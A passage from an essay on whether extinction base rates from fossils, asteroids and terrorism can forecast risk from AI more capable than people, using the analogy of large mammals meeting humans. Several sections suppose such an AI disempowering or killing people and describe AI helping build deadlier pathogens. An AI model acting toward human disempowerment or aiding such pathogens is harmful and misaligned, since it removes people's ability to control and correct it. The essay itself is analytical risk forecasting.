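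*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* attributes the threats that humans have created to general intelligence itself, and questions whether intelligence helps a species last. The paper contrasts *Homo sapiens*, which is about 300,000 years old, with horseshoe crabs, which have lasted over 450 million years. That comparison is unfair because it sets one species against a whole group of species. Mammals as a group have lasted over 200 million years.

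The argument about self-made threats is better, and it implies that the natural extinction rate is too low for humans.

### Faster than evolution

METR measures an AI system by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, an increase of more than 1,400 times. By November, METR was reporting up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. Hominin brains changed much more slowly, taking about three million years to triple in size, although brain size and task length measure different things.

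If African mammals survived because they had millions of years to adapt to hominins, the shorter time people have to adapt to new technologies should raise the estimate of risk. A few decades is only one or two human generations, far too short for much genetic change. But unlike mammoths, people can change their laws, habits and defences within a few years.

A useful new trait also takes many generations to spread through a species, but a company can run thousands of copies of a new AI system on the day it finishes training. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that essential institutions may fail together if they rely on the same AI models. Humanity's wide geographic range gives less protection against a fault that every copy shares.

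### One species and one newcomer

Humans aren't a random draw from any of these classes. Their wide geographic range lowers the estimate of extinction risk from natural hazards. In the newcomer analogy, body size matters, and adult humans fall between the sizes that suffered light losses and those that suffered heavy ones. Humans would also be the most capable species on Earth when the newcomer arrived. This probably lowers the estimate too, but nobody can measure by how much because no extinct mammal was in that position.

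The number of extinctions overstates how much evidence there is about newcomers. At least 168 species of large mammal died out, but mostly after the arrival of the same newcomer, *Homo sapiens*. If we found a 169th, we would learn a little more about how dangerous humans are and almost nothing about how dangerous a different newcomer would be. The small sample of newcomers makes the risk estimate more uncertain, but not higher or lower.

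If a fifth of the disappearances in a sample were pseudoextinctions (one species evolving into another), a measured natural rate of 1 extinction per million species-years should be corrected to 0.8. That correction is small for a forecast about this century. In later centuries, though, our descendants might change themselves so much that a palaeontologist would give them a new species name, and people would disagree about whether that counted as extinction.

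Disempowerment has the opposite effect on a forecast, because an estimate of the risk of any permanent loss of control will be too low if it counts only extinctions. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how disempowerment could happen without a disaster, as people gradually hand important decisions to AI. Delegation becomes disempowerment only if people lose the power to reverse it, and even then their fossils would look like those of a thriving species.

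### Do unequal species usually coexist?

Some people think the newcomer analogy is too gloomy because most pairs of unequal species cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Humans could probably wipe out honeybees but benefit from their pollination. We avoid jellyfish when we can and ignore most plankton. A more capable AI would also have many options besides killing people, and growing abilities would make cooperation and avoidance easier for it as well as killing.

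Most pairs of species hardly meet, so counting the pairs that coexist makes coexistence look safer than it is. Large mammals are a better sample, because humans wanted their meat or their land. About 34% of those species died out. Of the surviving species in the genomic study that Svenning and colleagues cite, more than 90% declined severely. If those species are typical of the survivors, about 59% of large mammal species survived in much smaller numbers, and only about 7% avoided both extinction and severe decline. Climate may have caused some of the declines, but the most common outcome still seems to have been survival with heavy losses. The human equivalent would be a catastrophe or disempowerment, not extinction.

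Greater ability doesn't always make restraint as attractive as harm. Blue whales were too fast for sailing ships, so whalers mostly left them alone until steam power and explosive harpoons made them easy to kill. Their numbers around Antarctica then fell by more than 99%. They survived because governments agreed to stop the hunting, a decision the whales couldn't influence.

Usefulness may not protect a species for long either. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 but about three million by 1960, because tractors and cars had replaced them. Horses were in no danger of extinction, but their numbers depended on how much work people had for them. If people are protected because AI depends on human labour, their numbers could also fall once it no longer does.

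### Slow declines and sudden ends

Species and civilisations usually decline slowly. Some forecasters conclude from this that a sudden end for humanity, within days or months, should seem unlikely unless there is strong evidence for it.

Fossils are poor evidence of how quickly a species died out, because their dates are too coarse to distinguish a species that died out in a month from one that took several centuries. The length of a mass extinction doesn't show this either. A mass extinction could last 100,000 years even if each species died out within ten, because different species could die out at different times.

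A single extinction can also combine a slow decline with a sudden end. Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, once lived along the coasts of the North Pacific from Japan to California. By the time European explorers found it in 1741, it survived only around a few remote islands. Hunters killed the last known ones within 27 years.

Humans can also stop a slow threat more easily than a fast one. Suppose that out of 1,000 serious threats, 900 are slow and 100 are fast, and that people stop 99% of the slow threats and half of the fast ones. They would fail to stop nine slow threats and 50 fast ones. About 85% of the unstopped threats would be fast, even though most of the original threats were slow. So the slow decline of other species is only weak evidence against a sudden end for ours.

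### A four-part test

Before using a base rate, a forecaster can compare the past cases with the new one in four ways:

1. **Same process.** Would the new hazard kill in the same way as the old one?
2. **Same exposure.** Did the past cases face the hazard as often, and for as long, as people will?
3. **Same time unit.** Can the forecaster convert the past frequency into a chance per year or per century?
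4. **Same outcome.** Does the past count record the outcome in the forecast, such as extinction or disempowerment?

If only the time unit differs, a constant-rate formula may be enough to correct for it. If the exposure differs, the forecaster has to adjust the rate and widen the range. If the process differs, there is no standard correction, and past cases are more useful for suggesting what could go wrong than for giving a probability.

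| | Asteroids | Engineered pathogens | AI more capable than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest past cases | Earlier impacts | Natural diseases and past attacks | Species that met a more capable newcomer |
| Process | Same | Partly the same | Mostly different |
| Exposure | Similar, with a long record | Changing as more people gain the ability | None so far |
| Time unit | Impacts per century | Outbreaks or attacks per year | Extinctions per newcomer, over thousands of years |
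| Outcome | Extinctions of other species | Mostly deaths, with few extinctions | Extinctions, but not disempowerment |

The comparison comes closest to holding for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for them because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones and can estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. The effect on humanity is less certain because humans, unlike the species that died out after earlier impacts, have food stores. According to titotal, there is also no reliable way to estimate the chance that people would deflect a large asteroid.

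A forecaster can leave out deflection and estimate the risk if people do nothing. A reader's comment on AI as Normal Technology explains that this doesn't work for AI because if people do nothing, there is no AI and no risk. Companies also work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a product, so the risk without any precautions is hard to estimate.

The comparison holds only partly for engineered pathogens. An engineered disease would infect people in the same ways as a natural one, but natural selection wouldn't limit its deadliness as much. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the concern that AI could help people make pathogens that are deadlier, more transmissible and harder to treat than natural ones. Estimates based on the record of natural disease would therefore probably understate the harm a capable attacker could do. The record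 also contains no information about how many such attackers there will be.

Unlike the fossil record, data on past terrorist attacks include deliberate attackers, but few of those attacks used diseases. titotal extends a trend from over 13,000 attacks to the entire human population, which gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over 50 years, but advises against taking this number very seriously. The trend holds over about three powers of ten in deaths per attack, and the forecast extends it over seven more. The trend's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven powers of ten, that difference changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

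The comparison is weakest for AI. As titotal notes, deaths from AI so far come from current systems, not the future ones that people worry about. The large mammals that died out after humans arrived did face a more capable species, but they hadn't built it, it didn't depend on them, and it spread over thousands of years.

The comparison also breaks down on time scale. Losing 34% of species in 40,000 years is about 0.1% per century. If AI changed the world a thousand times as fast as humans did, the same loss would take only 40 years. Fossils can't show which rate applies to AI. A forecaster can use these extinctions to decide what to watch, such as whether AI still depends on people and how much time people have to adapt. But they shouldn't treat the share of species that died out as the probability of human extinction.
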